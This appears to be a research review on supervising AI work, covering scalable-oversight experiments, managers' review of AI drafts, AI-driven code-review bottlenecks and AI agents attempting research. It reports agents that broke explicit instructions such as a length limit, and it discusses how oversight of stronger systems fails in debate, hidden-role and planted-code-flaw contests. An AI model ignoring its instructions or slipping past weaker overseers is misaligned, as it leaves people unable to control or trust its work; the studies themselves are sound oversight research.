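A critic's objection is easier for a supervisor to use than a clean report, because the supervisor can check the fault it describes. If the critic finds no fault, the supervisor cannot tell whether the work is sound or the critic has the same blind spot as the system that did the work. Shi and colleagues' data suggest that shared blind spots are common. The correlation between Sonnet's errors and Gemini's was 0.60, where 1 would mean that they always failed on the same items, compared with 0.41 between people's errors and a model's. Someone who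 always picked the right answer when one was available would have scored 74.9% choosing between the two models' answers, but at least 78% choosing between people's answers and one model's.

In a debate, the supervisor assigns two AI systems different answers to defend. The systems present evidence and reply to each other over several rounds, and the supervisor, who needs only to follow the argument, picks the more convincing case. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose when a capable opponent is looking for its flaws.

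Experiments before 2025 gave mixed results. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that a single round of debate did not help people answer hard reading questions. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had people judge debates about stories they could not read. The judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw neither the story nor a debate. The debaters could quote the story, and software confirmed the quotations were real.

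Debate may therefore suit disputes about the contents of a contract or a set of accounts, where the debaters can quote a text the supervisor has no time to read. It is less promising for the expansion plan, because no document can show what Polish customers will buy in eight years, so a persuasive case for the wrong answer is hard to expose.

### How oversight changes as the gap widens

The two large experiments differ in how far the AI was ahead of the people checking it.

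| | Xu and colleagues | Shi and colleagues (Sonnet) |
|---|---|---|
| People, several raters combined | 49.9% | 62.5% |
| AI alone | 68.9% | 65.3% |
| People right and AI wrong | 8.9% | 12.7% |
| Perfect choice between the two | about 78% | 78.0% |
| Routing, compared with the better of the two | +0.4 points at best | −0.3 points on average |

People were right about roughly 29% of the AI's errors when they were 19 points behind it, and about 37% when they were three points behind. That fits the idea that people have less to add when the gap is wider, but the experiments used different questions and models, so the gap may not explain the difference.

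A better system also leaves fewer errors to correct. If an agent is right 99% of the time and people would correctly answer 29% of the cases it gets wrong, then always choosing whichever of them is right would raise accuracy by only about 0.3 percentage points. Both experiments may overstate how much people could add on ordinary work, because the researchers chose tasks that the models often got wrong.

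In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied how a gap in ability affects oversight, using AI systems as both overseers and overseen. They treated oversight as a contest and gave each side an Elo rating, as in chess. A 400-point gap means the stronger side should win about ten games in eleven. They estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points stronger than the original overseer, even with a chain of intermediate systems, each supervising the next. The estimates were about 52% for debate, but between 9% and 14% for a game of hidden roles, finding a flaw planted in code, and a war game. All of these estimates fell further as the gap grew.

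These figures suggest that how well checking works depends heavily on the kind of task, and that a company can't assume a checking method will keep working after it upgrades the agent. They come from curves fitted to contests between language models in which one side was trying to win, so they don't predict how often a manager will miss an honest mistake in an invoice.

The evidence on human raters has limits too. GPT-5-mini is a small model that was well behind the best systems when Xu and colleagues published. Both groups recruited raters online instead of using specialists, who might catch errors that others miss, particularly in graduate-level science. Rishub Jain led both projects and the earlier fact-checking experiment, so the three studies are not independent.

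### What a manager can use now

Automatic tests are the safest place to start because a program applies the same rule to every result. Someone who knows the work should write the rules and review them whenever the agent's job changes. If the agent writes its own tests, they may contain the same misunderstanding as its work.

When tests can't show whether work is correct, a manager can ask the agent for the evidence behind each claim and hide its conclusion from the reviewer until the reviewer has reached their own. Shi and colleagues recommend trying this, based on the fact-checking experiment in which raters did well with evidence but no verdict. A critic can then look for specific faults. The manager should record how many of its objections are right, since a critic that raises too many false alarms will use up the time it was supposed to save.

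Confidence scores can help decide which cases to review first, but someone should also check a random sample of the agent's confident answers. If a manager checked 60 randomly chosen invoices a week from those the agent was confident about, and 5% of these were wrong, the sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one error. If 1% were wrong, the chance would be about 45%, so the manager would need to combine several weeks of results before drawing conclusions.

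The furniture chain cannot use any of these methods to find out whether it should open 40 shops in Poland, but it can make the plan easier to check. It could open three shops first and decide beforehand what level of sales, by what date, would justify opening the rest.

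## Experiments with managers and teams in companies

Managers, unlike the online raters in most of the checking experiments, have a reputation at their company to protect and colleagues they can pass a doubtful document to. What their company calls an AI system may also affect how carefully they check its work. Wiles and colleagues tested this by giving managers in human resources (HR) and finance the same flawed documents and telling them that the author was an AI tool, an AI employee or a human employee. On average, calling the AI an employee instead of a tool made no statistically significant difference to how well managers found errors, how often they asked for another review or whom they held responsible.

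The label did seem to matter to managers whose companies already list AI agents on their organisation charts. This narrower result, which has received most of the publicity, comes from a March 2026 draft marked as preliminary.

### The AI-employee experiment

Wiles and colleagues recruited 1,261 managers through a firm that finds professionals for business research. All worked in the private sector and reviewed documents in their field at least once a quarter, and about two thirds were directors, vice presidents or executives. In an opening survey, 31% said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company lists AI agents on its organization charts. Some companies describe AI as both a teammate and a tool. Among managers whose companies list agents, 51% said leaders call AI a teammate and 76% said they call it a tool.

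About a week later, 857 of the managers returned for the experiment, and the researchers excluded 44 who failed an attention check. The remaining 813 had 20 minutes to review as many of five documents as they could. Finance managers reviewed budget documents and HR managers reviewed job descriptions, all containing errors the researchers had planted.

Only the introduction differed between the groups. One group read that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool they had recently started using. A second group read that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee that had joined their team as a direct report six months earlier and appeared on the department's organisation chart. The third group read much the same description of Alex, a person the company had recently hired.

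These descriptions differ in more than the word "employee". The tool was new, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for half a year, so a manager might have checked ALEX-3's work less closely because it seemed better established. Some managers also missed the label. Afterwards, about 89% of the AI-employee group but only 76% of the tool group could say who had drafted the documents.

### Measuring accuracy with F1

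To measure how well managers reviewed the documents, Wiles and colleagues used a score called F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of a manager's flags that mark real errors. Recall is the share of the errors that the manager finds. F1 is then

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the documents contain 20 errors and a manager flags 10 passages, 7 of them correctly. Precision is 0.70, recall is 0.35 and F1 is 0.47. F1 stays close to the lower of the two figures, so a manager cannot score well by flagging everything or by flagging only one obvious mistake. If only 6 of the 10 flags were correct, F1 would fall to 0.40.

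Managers in the tool group missed more than half of the errors in the documents they reviewed (average recall 0.41), although they were experienced reviewers doing a familiar kind of task. About three in ten of their flags were wrong (average precision 0.70), and their average F1 was 0.48.

The AI-employee label changed the average F1 by less than 0.01. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the draft's standard errors, runs from a fall of about 0.04 to a rise of about 0.03, so a large average effect is unlikely.

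The researchers also asked managers whether they wanted someone else to review the documents. Nearly everyone said yes when there was no penalty for asking. The researchers then repeated the offer with reward tickets at stake. A manager who asked for another review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. A manager who declined kept the tickets they had. Managers could therefore expect to gain tickets by asking only if they thought they had probably missed most of the errors. In the tool group, 46% asked for another review. The label raised this share by about 2 percentage points on average, but the interval is wide, from about 6 points fewer to 11 points more.

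### Managers with AI agents on the chart

The results differ for managers whose companies list AI agents on their organization charts. The table shows the average for the tool group and how much it changed when the researchers called the author an AI employee.

| Outcome | All managers: AI tool | All managers: change | Agents on chart: AI tool | Agents on chart: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.48 | −0.004 | 0.44 | −0.069 |
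| Asked for a further review, with tickets at stake | 46% | +2.6 points | 50% | +22.1 points |
| Responsibility given to themselves | 59% | −1.7 points | 51% | −9.3 points |
| Responsibility given to the AI system | 14% | +3.2 points | 19% | +8.4 points |

Wiles and colleagues expected a difference of this kind. They argue that "AI employee" means nothing to a manager who has never worked with one, but has a definite meaning in a company that has given agents formal roles. Calling the author a human employee did not produce the same pattern. In companies with agents on the chart, managers who thought a person had written the documents had a slightly higher F1 than those who thought they had used a tool.

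The researchers assigned the labels at random, so comparing labels within this group is still fair, but the sample is small. If the group made up 23% of the 813 managers, as it did in the survey, it had about 190 people, or roughly 60 per label.

Wiles and colleagues could not assign managers to companies at random, however, so the experiment cannot show that putting agents on a chart makes managers react to the label in this way. Companies that list agents tend to be larger, and their respondents were more junior. The researchers found that daily AI use, working in the technology industry and company size did not produce the same pattern, but they do not report checking seniority. They registered their outcomes in advance but do not say whether they also registered this comparison between groups, which matters because researchers who compare enough groups will eventually find a difference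 by chance.

The draft's graphs show 90% confidence intervals rather than the more common 95%. The 90% intervals are narrower, so they exclude zero more easily. If the label had no effect, about one in ten would exclude zero by chance, compared with one in twenty for 95% intervals.

The draft's tables allow a stricter test of whether the label affected these managers differently from the rest. The evidence is strongest for the rise in paid escalation, where the 95% interval for the difference is about 8 to 42 percentage points. The loss of accuracy only just passes the usual test, with an interval for F1 that runs from a fall of 0.16 to a fall of less than 0.01. The shift in responsibility fails the test, because the intervals for both measures include zero.

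The rise in escalation may have been reasonable. Under the ticket rule, managers who had missed most of the errors were right to ask for help. Among managers with agents on the chart, the AI-employee label made managers' escalation decisions match their actual performance better, by about 17 percentage points. These managers checked less well but seem to have been partly aware of it. Escalation helps a company only if somebody has time to do the second review properly. Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, is more critical. In an interview with Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, he calls the extra requests "passing the buck" and says that they create more work for someone else.

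### The accountability gap

After the review, managers divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, the organisation's leaders and the AI system. Among managers with agents on the chart, the AI-employee label lowered their own share from 51 points to about 42 and raised the AI's share from 19 to about 27.

Wiles and colleagues argue that this creates a gap between the responsibility people feel and the responsibility anyone can enforce. A company can retrain a careless employee, withhold a bonus or dismiss them, but none of these penalties has any effect on an AI system. One manager told the researchers that nobody would give the AI a poor performance review for a mistake, and yet "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology." In *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, Krass describes a company that named its agent Kevin. When errors occur, people there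 ask why Kevin made a mistake, and they may never ask who set Kevin's permissions or approved its work.

Managers also share responsibility with human subordinates. Managers who were told that a person had drafted the documents assigned their team about 12 points more of the responsibility than the tool group did, while their own share hardly changed. Unlike an AI, a human Alex can be asked to explain the mistake and can suffer for it.

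The points measure only how managers felt after a short exercise in which a bad budget would harm nobody. A manager who assigns 27 points to an AI system might still check its work carefully if their own job depended on the result. To close the gap, Wiles and colleagues recommend that companies name a person who is accountable for each agent, set minimum standards for reviewing important decisions, and stop staff from escalating work instead of checking it. They did not test any of these measures. Researchers could test the first cheaply by repeating the experiment and telling half of the managers in the ALEX-3 group that they would have to answer for any remaining errors.

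### How the findings reached the business press

Kropp and two of his co-authors on the draft work for Boston Consulting Group (BCG). In May 2026, they and another colleague presented the study in the *Harvard Business Review* article *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026). According to BCG's summary, when the AI was framed as an employee, managers found 18% fewer errors, individual accountability fell by 9 percentage points, and the accountability given to the AI rose by 8 points.

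BCG's summary attributes these figures to a study of more than 1,200 managers and does not mention the smaller group. But the 9 and 8 points match the March results for managers with agents on the chart, while the figures for all managers were about 2 and 3 points. Unless the analysis changed between March and May, the summary would mislead readers into thinking that the label affects managers in general, because the draft found no significant effect across all managers. Krass's account for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy does say that the overall differences were insignificant.

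Some reports also confuse the survey with the experiment. Rogelberg writes that participants in the AI-employee group were 7% more concerned that AI would replace them and had 10% less trust in how their workplace would use it. In the March draft, however, the label had no detectable effect on job insecurity. About a fifth of managers reported it, whichever description they had read.

In the survey, managers whose leaders presented AI as a teammate or employee were keener to adopt it and more optimistic, but also more worried about their jobs and less trusting of how the company would use AI. Where leaders presented AI as a tool, managers were also keen to adopt it but not noticeably more worried. These are correlations, so the wording may not be the cause. A company that plans to replace staff may be more likely to call its software an employee, and its managers would have reason to worry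 whatever the software was called.

Companies often hope that giving an agent a name and a job title will help staff accept it. In the experiment, the label did not make managers more willing to adopt AI, but about 89% of the tool group already wanted to, which left little room for an increase. The label did make managers more comfortable with the idea of managing an AI employee. About 69% were comfortable with it, compared with 58% in the tool group. This was not one of the study's main outcomes, but if the result holds up, a label can make managers more comfortable supervising an agent without improving how well they supervise it.

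### The case for treating agents like employees

Six weeks before BCG's article, *Harvard Business Review* published the opposite advice. Fuller (2026), in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, argues that companies get too little from AI because they have not reorganised work around it. He thinks they should treat agents less like new technology and more like employees, which he says helps leaders decide what work to give to people and what to give to machines. His plan includes a job description setting out which decisions the agent may take, clear performance measures and a human supervisor for each agent. He also suggests starting with tasks that staff find frustrating, since they will more readily accept an agent that takes these over.

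Telang, Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *To Scale AI Agents Successfully, Think of Them Like Team Members*, recommend giving each agent reliable data, fixed controls on what it can do, and its own digital identity with limited permissions.

Fuller largely agrees with Wiles and colleagues on practical measures. Both want a named person to oversee each agent and explicit standards for its work, but they differ on whether it helps to think of the agent as an employee. The experiment does not refute Fuller's plan, because the managers who read about ALEX-3 did not get the management system that he thinks should come with the title. They received no job description for the agent, no performance figures and no rules for reviewing its work. Fuller argues from management practice and does not offer an experiment comparing companies that followed his plan with companies that did not.

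A company can limit an AI agent's access to the payments system, measure its error rate every month and name the finance manager who answers for it without giving the agent a human name or a place on the organisation chart. On present evidence, the access limits and error measurements are easier to justify than the human name.

### Individuals, pairs and AI at Procter & Gamble

In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) studied people at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble who used AI to develop ideas, rather than reviewing a finished draft. The working paper covers 776 professionals, and the published version covers 791. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, who led the study, also ran the experiment with recruiters described earlier.

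The researchers assigned professionals at random to work alone or in pairs, and with or without generative AI. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Participants spent a full working day on a real product problem from their own business unit, and the company presented the best proposals to the unit's leaders. Several independent evaluators, who had no time limit, judged the quality of each proposal.

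People working alone with AI produced proposals about as good as those of pairs without it. Without AI, research staff tended to suggest technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but both groups came up with more balanced proposals when they used it. In effect, the AI supplied some of the knowledge that would normally come from a colleague in another department.

People who used AI also reported more positive emotions and fewer negative ones than people working alone without it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues think this suggests that AI can provide part of the social and motivational benefit of a teammate. But participants reported their own emotions on a single day, when using AI this way may still have been new to them, so the results do not show how people would feel after a year in which AI had replaced most of their conversations with colleagues.

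The researchers also studied generating ideas and choosing between them separately. AI mainly improved the ideas people had to choose from, and did little to help them choose the best one. Human judgement therefore still mattered in choosing an idea, which is close to what a supervisor does when an agent presents several options.

A company that replaces a pair with one person using AI, as these results might suggest it can, loses someone who could spot mistakes as well as contribute ideas. A marketing manager who uses AI to propose a new detergent formula may be unable to tell whether the chemistry works, whereas a colleague from the laboratory could. In the experiment, outside evaluators judged the finished proposals, but at an ordinary company someone on the staff would have to do that.

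The experiment had no condition in which AI worked alone, so it can show augmentation, meaning that individuals did better with AI than without it, but not whether the professionals improved on what the AI would have proposed by itself. The technology was also older, since the researchers ran the experiment in the summer of 2024, according to *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a post by one of them on One Useful Thing. With a current system, individuals might do better relative to pairs, or might add less to what the AI produces.

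### A compulsory way of working together

If AI helps pairs, a company might try to help them further by telling them how to use it. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) tested this approach with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap. The researchers all work for Microsoft, and every participant had access to its assistant, Copilot.

The employees worked in pairs and had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for adopting AI in their part of the business. Half of the pairs could use Copilot however they liked. The others had to follow three steps:

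1. Meet on a video call.
2. Talk through the plan, so that the software produced a transcript of the conversation.
3. Ask Copilot to write a first draft from the transcript.

Pairs who followed their own methods scored an average of 15.6 out of 22, compared with 10.7 for pairs assigned to the compulsory method. In the first group, 4 of the 97 pairs failed to produce a document, compared with 26 of the 97 in the second.

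Much of the trouble was in getting partners together. Of the 165 participants in the compulsory group whom the researchers could classify, 77 never met their partner online, 51 met but used Copilot separately or not at all, and only 37 followed the instructions. Even the pairs who followed them averaged 12.5, well below the pairs who worked freely, although the compliant pairs were not a random selection of their group. Farach and colleagues suggest that the method took time away from the content, and that Copilot had little information about the company and was writing from a conversation.

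Other factors may explain part of the gap. The pairs who worked freely were all tested in the morning, and those with the compulsory method were all tested in the afternoon. Farach and colleagues argue that tiredness alone cannot explain the gap, because studies of time of day find effects less than half as large. A slow network or an overworked organiser in the afternoon might still have contributed. The documents were also graded by an AI model that tended to give longer ones higher marks, and the pairs who worked freely wrote much more. Adjusting for length reduced the gap from 5.0 points to 3.3. Human graders gave lower marks than the model but ranked the plans in a similar order.

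These results suggest caution about the approval procedures discussed in the previous section. In that simulation, a team did better after agreeing who must approve which actions, but simulated colleagues always join calls. A company that requires two people to review an agent's work together should first check whether they can do so in the time available, and what they do when one is busy.

The same employees then did a second task alone, which again tested whether it matters how a company describes AI. Those from the compulsory group received training that presented AI as a "thought partner" and compared it to a smart intern, while the others learned about Copilot's features. The two groups averaged 18.1 and 17.3 out of 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance. More people in the first group got full marks (77% against 62%), but the researchers chose that comparison after seeing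 that most people had reached the maximum. More than half of the first group also submitted nothing, compared with 37% of the other, so those who did submit may have been the more capable ones.

Employees who had the "thought partner" training became more positive about experimenting with AI during the second task. But they had started the task in a worse mood after struggling with the compulsory method, so Farach and colleagues think they were probably just recovering.

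Neither task tested whether people noticed mistakes in Copilot's work. The graders gave marks for identifying opportunities and risks, proposing specific actions and showing insight, and a plan could score well on all of these while relying on a wrong figure. The experiment also had no group working without AI and no documents written by Copilot alone.

### Making advertisements with an agent

In the Gap experiment, Copilot acted when someone prompted it. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, gave AI agents more initiative. They recruited 1,258 people online, rather than company employees, to make advertisements for a real think tank. Each person worked with one agent in a shared workspace for 40 minutes. The agent could chat, rewrite the text, and choose or generate images while the person worked on the same advertisement. Only the person could submit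 it, so they kept formal authority even when the agent had done most of the work.

Ju and Aral measured each participant's personality with a short questionnaire and gave the agents randomly chosen instructions to show high or low levels of five traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness. The teams made 7,266 advertisements, which 1,168 other people rated.

Some combinations did noticeably worse. Advertisements scored 0.39 standard deviations lower when extraverted people worked with conscientious agents, 0.29 lower when conscientious people worked with agreeable agents, and 0.26 lower when people high in neuroticism worked with conscientious agents. The researchers used a language model to analyse the conversations and found that agents in these three combinations pushed back slightly less and followed directions slightly more. An agent that rarely disagrees may therefore produce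 worse work, though the differences in behaviour were small and the researchers did not vary disagreement directly.

Participants answered 35 questions about communication, effort and other aspects of teamwork, and no combination made a statistically clear difference to their answers. A company that asks its staff how well they work with an agent could therefore miss a loss of quality.

Higher-rated advertisements did somewhat better commercially. Ju and Aral ran 1,152 of the advertisements on the social network X, where people saw them nearly 5 million times. Advertisements whose text scored one standard deviation higher had a 7.0% higher click-through rate, and those whose image scored one standard deviation higher had a 3.9% lower cost per click. These associations between quality and performance don't test the personality combinations.

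Matching staff to agents on this evidence would be premature. The participants were new to their agent and worked with it for less than an hour in October 2024. Someone who finds an agent too compliant on the first day may learn within a week to ask it for objections. Ju and Aral compared agents with different personalities, so the results also do not show whether the people or the agents would have done better alone.

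### Supervising a better system for months

The longest of these experiments lasted a day. Wiles and colleagues told managers that ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months, but the managers had never seen it get a budget right or make a serious mistake, and they hadn't learned which kinds of document it handled badly. Supervisors who work with an agent for months might check it less as good results accumulate, or they might learn where it tends to go wrong and check those places more closely.

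The experiment also did not show that ALEX-3 outperformed its supervisors. Its documents contained errors for managers to find, and the researchers did not measure how well the managers would have drafted the same documents. A better agent would make fewer errors, so a larger share of the managers' flags would be false alarms, as with the rare errors discussed earlier.

A company could run a longer test with work it already has. If 30 supervisors each reviewed 100 invoices a day from an agent that is right 99% of the time, they would see about 600 errors in total over 20 working days. That should be enough to show whether the share they catch falls from 40% to 30% over several months. The company could randomly vary whether supervisors see the agent described as a tool or as an employee, or whether they are personally accountable for errors. It would need independent auditors to establish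 the right answers. It would also have to keep the agent's original decisions and compare them with the reviewed ones to learn whether the reviews were still improving the agent's work.

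## Work records on AI output and human review

Software companies already keep the months of records that a longer test of supervision would need, because their systems log every code change and who approved it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses such records to follow one company from January 2024 to April 2026. Each developer's output roughly doubled, but human review did not keep up.

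### A company that set out to double its output

A pull request is a proposal to change a program's code. A developer writes the change on a separate copy of the code and asks colleagues to review it. A reviewer can comment, ask for corrections or approve, and someone then merges the change into the main version. If the change causes trouble, the company can revert, or undo, it with another pull request. In accounts payable, the packet that Heath Ledger prepares would be the pull request, and releasing the payment would be the merge.

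He and colleagues obtained records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a company that sells software to other businesses and has several hundred engineers. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked the engineers to double their productivity within 12 months by using AI, and chose merged pull requests per engineer per month as the measure. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not limit their use.

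Between January and April 2025, before the target, the average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month. In April 2026 the figure was 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. The company's own measure, which counts only merged pull requests and includes months in which an engineer produced none, rose to 2.31 times its earlier level.

### How much of the increase came from AI

Other things changed over the same months, so He and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences. They compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change in coworkers' output over the same period. For example, a developer might go from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after adopting an AI tool, while coworkers without one go from 20 to 24. The developer's output is then 1.5 times its old level and the coworkers' is 1.2 times theirs. Dividing 1.5 by 1.2 gives 1.25, so the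 estimated effect of AI is a 25% increase.

In He and colleagues' main estimate, AI had raised a developer's output to 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI, and the rest of the increase came as they used it more. In a less strict version of the comparison, output had doubled after nine months.

The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who have not yet adopted the tools, give increases of about 14% and 18%, neither of which is statistically significant at the 5% level. He et al. argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time. The cause matters less to reviewers than the volume, since they have to deal with every pull request.

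A public target also tempts people to game it, for example by splitting one change into three. He and colleagues found little sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the gains began when each developer started using AI, not when the company announced the target. Extra working days explain at most about a fifth of the increase. But AI may write longer code, and none of these checks measures how useful the code is.

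He and colleagues call their results an "upper envelope" because they show what AI can do under very favourable conditions, not what a typical company should expect. The company was young and keen on AI, and much of its code was recent. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% rise could be due to chance. The company also spent heavily. Its monthly bill for Claude Code, its main AI coding tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. The results reflect the tools of that period, and a company with newer ones might exceed them.

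### What happened to review

The company was also hiring, so its total pull requests rose to 3.1 times the level of early 2025. The number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, which doubled the load on each reviewer.

| | Before the target | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
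| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, the company later had 310, so the percentages alone don't show how the amount of work changed. Based on the percentages in the table, reviewers commented on 39 of the original 100 and about 65 of the later 310. There were 1.5 times as many reviewers by then, so this was only slightly more per person. Approvals without comment rose from 50 to about 155, or twice as many per person. Pull requests that nobody reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

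Each reviewer therefore commented about as much as before, and the additional work was approved without comment or handled by software. Individual reviewers' records also show this pattern. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled.

Careful review also became slower. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received comments took more than about 63 hours from first draft to merging. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall times recovered sooner because more pull requests were being merged without comments.

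The records show no sign of a sudden fall in quality. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the share of unmerged pull requests rose from 9% to 15%. The share that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. Developers opened a bug fix within a week of an AI-written change 5.3 percentage points more often than after other changes, but they also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often. They seem to have been busier in general rather than with repairs in particular.

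### Five hours of review

Suppose a reviewer receives ten changes a week and spends 30 minutes on each, or five hours in total. If the number of changes rises to 2.09 times its old level, or about 21, the reviewer has only about 14 minutes for each in the same five hours. The changes may also be longer. If each grows from 35 lines to 61, the reviewer would need to read more than three and a half times as fast to finish in that time.

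| Response | What happens each week | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| More reviewers | People spend 10.5 hours on 21 changes | The company must find 5.5 more hours from people who understand the code |
| Lighter review | People spend 14 minutes on each change | They may miss errors that take longer to find |
| Automated review | People review 10 changes fully and software reviews 11 | The software may miss the same errors as the AI that wrote the code |
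| Slower production | The team submits only 10 changes | The increase in output disappears |

The first response may take less extra time than it seems to. If AI saves developers several hours of writing a week, they could spend some of those hours reviewing. But engineers get no credit for reading a colleague's code if their target counts only merged pull requests, so they will tend to spend the saved time writing more.

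The company that He and colleagues studied mostly combined the second and third responses. Late in the study, it also began to let software approve some pull requests without a person. He and colleagues recommend that companies plan review capacity as carefully as they plan production. Companies should also decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and monitor the code that people no longer read. For example, a correction to a help page might go straight through, while a change to the payments system waits for a person.

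Slower production makes sense when a mistake would do more harm than a delay. A company can slow only the kinds of work that need careful human review.

### From writing code to releasing it

He and colleagues had no records of releases, so they could not tell whether customers received twice as much software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed output further in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, combining data on AI tool use with the public activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, and compared their later activity.

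Demirer and colleagues studied three generations of AI coding tools. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types, interactive agents write and edit code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents take a task and work on it alone. They first measured commits, which are saved bundles of related changes. Autocomplete raised commits by about 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to about 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. The effects were much smaller at later stages of production.

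| Output after adopting all three kinds of tool | Multiple of earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which every stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, such as reviewing changes or preparing a release. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, extra output from the previous stage is useless without extra human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate the elasticity at 0.25, which is close to zero.

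To see what this implies, let A be the output of the earlier stage and H the human effort at the next one, with both starting at 1. If the two have equal weight, which is an assumption made here for simplicity, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

final output = [(A⁻³ + H⁻³) / 2]^(−1/3)

Doubling A while H stays the same raises final output by only 21%. Multiplying A by 100 raises it by 26%, which is the limit for increases in A alone. To raise output further, the company would have to increase H too, by adding reviewers or making each hour of review more productive.

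Demirer and colleagues infer the human bottleneck from how the gains shrink, rather than from watching people review. Part of the shrinkage could also come from counting releases, which can understate progress. A team that releases monthly will still make 12 releases a year if each one contains twice as many features. The data also leave out most software that companies write for their own use and provide only indirect evidence about quality.

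They also checked whether people used the extra software. The number of new apps rose after mid-2025 in three of the four marketplaces they studied, most sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four. The additional apps may have been worse, or people may have needed longer to find them.

### Choosing a performance target

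An employer would conclude that AI had made developers 17 times as productive if it counted lines of code, but only 30% more productive if it counted releases. Lines of code would be a bad target because it would reward developers for writing long programs that someone else then has to check.

Pull requests are a better measure, but they count work before anyone knows its value, and they don't show how carefully people reviewed it. At the company with the doubling target, the official measure kept rising while the share of pull requests with a written human comment fell by almost half. He and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target, and recommend also tracking how much of the work people review and how thoroughly.

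Those figures can mislead too. An approval without comments counts towards coverage, and a reviewer with a quota of comments can write "looks good" on every change. The number of releases is closer to what customers receive, but a team can raise it by splitting one release into two. Sales and usage are closer still, but they also depend on marketing, competitors and luck, so they are unfair targets for an individual developer.

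A reasonable compromise is to set the target for a whole team, base it on the latest stage of production that the team can influence, and have someone outside the team check a sample of the work. In accounts payable, the target would count invoices the company paid correctly and on time instead of invoices an agent processed. Any measure has to count review as work, or the employees who check carefully will appear to be the least productive. Surveys and interviews are needed to find out how staff experience such targets.

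### The AI laboratories as an extreme case

Companies that build AI models also use them to write code and run experiments. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic describes this as an example of Amdahl's law, the principle that the slow parts of a process limit the benefit of speeding up the rest. If writing and reviewing code each take half the time, making the writing instant only doubles the overall speed.

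In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. It uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, where AI works without any person. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that at level 3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

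Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, which means it did most of the job in that share of the work while people supervised. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none of the areas that Anthropic measured had reached level 5.

These are Anthropic's measurements of its own work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company worked out the index from internal records such as Slack messages. Such messages may describe who did the work without showing who found the mistakes, and "supervises" could mean reading every line or glancing at a summary. Staff surveys would not easily solve this, because it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from surveys of this kind, according to evidence cited in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of an earlier Anthropic risk report. Ghaffary's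 *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data. These evaluators could check a sample of the ratings against what people did.

### Research that its reviewers rejected

Outside researchers found that agents could do the engineering in a research project but not produce research worth publishing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model credit and further computing credit to write its own paper. The original authors then graded that paper as if reviewing it for a conference.

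The agents did all the engineering without human help. The original authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They criticised the choice of data and experiments, and said the conclusions did not follow from the evidence. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, spent less than half of their model credit and broke explicit instructions, including the limit on length.

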